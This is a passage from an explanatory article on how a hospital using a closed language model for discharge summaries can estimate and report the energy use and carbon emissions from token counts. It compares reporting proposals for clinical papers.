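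A single borrowed per-query figure can hide all of this. Reynolds' 4.32 g per query would put the summaries at 432 kg a year, about 15 times the open-model estimate. Reynolds cites two sources for the figure, a Smartly.AI web page and a LinkedIn post. Duane, Larkin and Ashley's *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* estimates that a session of about 50 prompts uses 50 Wh and emits 24 g. At 1 Wh per prompt, the discharge summaries would use 100 kWh a year, which is close to the central estimates. But a per-prompt factor would also give 100 kWh for the same number of one-line questions, so the match doesn't show that the factor is reliable.

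### What the hospital can decide with these numbers

#### Two prompts on the same model

A prompt that uses both fewer input tokens and fewer output tokens than another uses less energy, whatever the model's size, provided the hospital counts reasoning tokens as output and caching works the same way for both prompts. The hospital can make this comparison without converting tokens to watt-hours.

When one token count falls and the other rises, whether total energy use rises depends on the energy ratio between output and input tokens. Suppose a new prompt cuts the notes from 3,000 to 2,000 tokens but omits the instruction to be brief, so the summary grows from 500 to 700 tokens. With 1,000 fewer input tokens and 200 more output tokens, the new prompt uses more energy if an output token takes more than five times as much as an input token. At a ratio of 8.4 it uses 9% more, and at 35 it uses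 29% more. At 1.1, the ratio implied by Microsoft's figures for a full server, it uses 22% less. The hospital can't be sure which prompt uses less energy, but it can avoid the problem by shortening the notes and keeping the instruction to be brief.

#### Two different models

Token counts alone can't show which of two models used more energy, because one may use many times as much energy per token as the other. For example, *IoT-enabled multimodal large language model-based framework for compositional food recognition* reports an average of 1,961 output tokens per meal from a Qwen model through an API, 2,893 from Gemini's web interface and 343 from a local Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, whose answers had to follow a strict format. Gemma probably used less energy with this format than it would have used writing free text. Whether it used less than Qwen depends on both models' energy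 per token and on how busy their servers were.

The hospital would therefore need an energy factor for each model, preferably from the same source and with the same boundary. It can ask the Sustainable AI Group for its CLEER factors, for example. If both models run in the same region, errors in the carbon intensity affect them equally and don't change the ranking, but errors in model size and batch size can. The low and high values for one model in the table above are more than tenfold apart, so only a large difference between two models is convincing.

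#### An emissions inventory

An inventory needs a total, which can be rough if it states its uncertainty. The hospital could write: "Drafting discharge summaries with AI emits about 30 kg CO2e a year (range 6 to 91 kg). This location-based estimate covers electricity use, including servers, idle machines and cooling. It excludes training and hardware manufacturing." Based on Google's figures, manufacturing and direct emissions would add about 12%.

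The hospital shouldn't use this estimate to claim a reduction from one year to the next unless its own token counts fell. If it switches to a lower energy factor, its reported emissions fall even though nothing has changed on the servers. The hospital can avoid this by recalculating the earlier year with the new factor, but only if it kept that year's token counts.

### What clinical papers should report

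Published studies often leave out the method as well as the data. *Evaluating the environmental sustainability of AI in radiology*, a systematic review, found six studies that measured carbon emissions or energy use. Two used carbon-tracking software, and the other four did not report how they calculated their figures.

Two recent proposals for medical research would improve on this. Mozafari and colleagues propose a minimum dataset for AI studies in general. *From precision to planetary health* (Pezel, Unger and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "carbon transparency statement" in papers on heart imaging. The table compares both with a list suited to closed models, which is filled in for the discharge summaries.

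| Item | Entry for the discharge summaries | Mozafari and colleagues | Pezel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Exact version name and dates of the calls | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tokens by type | 3,000 new input, no cached input, 500 visible output, no reasoning | Total count | Not listed |
| Calls per case | One, plus any retries | Not listed | Not listed |
| Region | As stated in the contract, or "unknown" | Yes, with dates | Through the carbon intensity |
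| Source of the energy factor | Microsoft's median for models above 200 billion parameters, rescaled for longer input | Whether measured or estimated | Meter or tracking software |
| System boundary | Servers, idle machines and cooling | PUE, water use and hardware | PUE and all development work |
| Carbon intensity | 350 g/kWh, location-based | Yes | Yes, location-based and market-based |
| Range | 18 to 183 kWh and 6 to 64 kg a year | Provided by the calculator | Sensitivity test if PUE is unknown |

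Both proposals mainly suit researchers who control their own hardware. Mozafari and colleagues ask for the type and number of chips, their average utilisation and the batch size. A hospital that uses a closed model could give the token count and perhaps the region, but not most of the rest. Pezel and colleagues focus on training, and ask for the number of training runs and the total GPU-hours.

Their request that papers include discarded experiments, not just the final one, carries over well to closed models. For a study of discharge summaries, that means counting the tokens used to develop and test the prompt. A team that tried each of 40 prompts on 500 records would have made 20,000 calls before the first real summary, a fifth of the yearly total.

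Mozafari and colleagues ask for emissions per 1,000 tokens or per request, and they grade models from A to E on the per-token figure. But emissions per 1,000 tokens can fall when a request becomes more wasteful. If the hospital doubled its input to 6,000 tokens, each summary would use 42% more energy, assuming an output token uses 8.4 times as much energy as an input token. The figure per 1,000 tokens would still fall by 24%, because the added tokens are all input. Emissions per patient, which Pezel and colleagues suggest as one option, would show the increase.

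Carbon totals also need a breakdown. In one example from Mozafari and colleagues, a university cluster uses 1,900 kWh a month at 250 g/kWh with a PUE of 1.4. They list a total of 665 kg in their table and state that it includes hardware manufacturing, but those three numbers multiply to exactly 665 kg, which leaves nothing for the hardware. Readers can spot this problem only because Mozafari and colleagues published their inputs.

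The average reported for token counts should suit their use. Zhang and colleagues reported the median and interquartile range of the tokens used by their diagnostic agent, which describe a typical case well. Estimating a year's energy use requires the mean or the total instead.

Broader guidance has begun to treat environmental impact as part of responsible AI. *How healthcare and the environment can benefit from 'Green' AI* reported in October 2026 on a review of 47 healthcare studies that considered sustainability. The review, published in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* and co-written by Alok Mishra of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, argues that environmental consequences deserve the same weight as privacy, bias, fairness and transparency. That supports requiring disclosure, but researchers still need to know which numbers to disclose for a model whose power use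 they can't measure.

Doctors may not want this extra work. In the same news report, the oncologist Åsmund Flobak says that colleagues don't actively discuss environmental impact when they introduce AI, and that the matter belongs at policy level. Most of the list above needs no decision from a clinician. Software can save the model version and token counts with every call, and the procurement office can ask the vendor for the region.

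#### Should papers publish token counts without converting them?

There are strong reasons to report token counts without converting them to energy. The counts are observed, but a watt-hour estimate for a closed model rests mostly on assumptions, and readers tend to quote the estimate without its range. Energy factors also go out of date. If the provider later publishes a measured figure for the model, anyone with the original counts can quickly recalculate the energy.

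Fink and colleagues were similarly cautious with the GPT-4 models and reported only their response times and costs. This avoided a doubtful carbon figure, but neither measure is as useful as a token count. Providers usually charge different prices for input and output, so readers can't work out from a total cost how many tokens of each type the study used.

However, token counts alone mean little to a hospital manager, and a reader who needs a carbon figure will convert them anyway, perhaps using the 4.32 g per query from a LinkedIn post. The researchers can convert them more carefully because they know more than their readers about caching, retries and reasoning.

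It is better to publish token counts in every paper and convert them to energy or carbon only when the question requires it. Comparing two prompts on one closed model requires only the counts. If a study makes a claim about carbon, it should add the conversion as a separate step, giving a range and stating every factor so that readers can substitute their own values.
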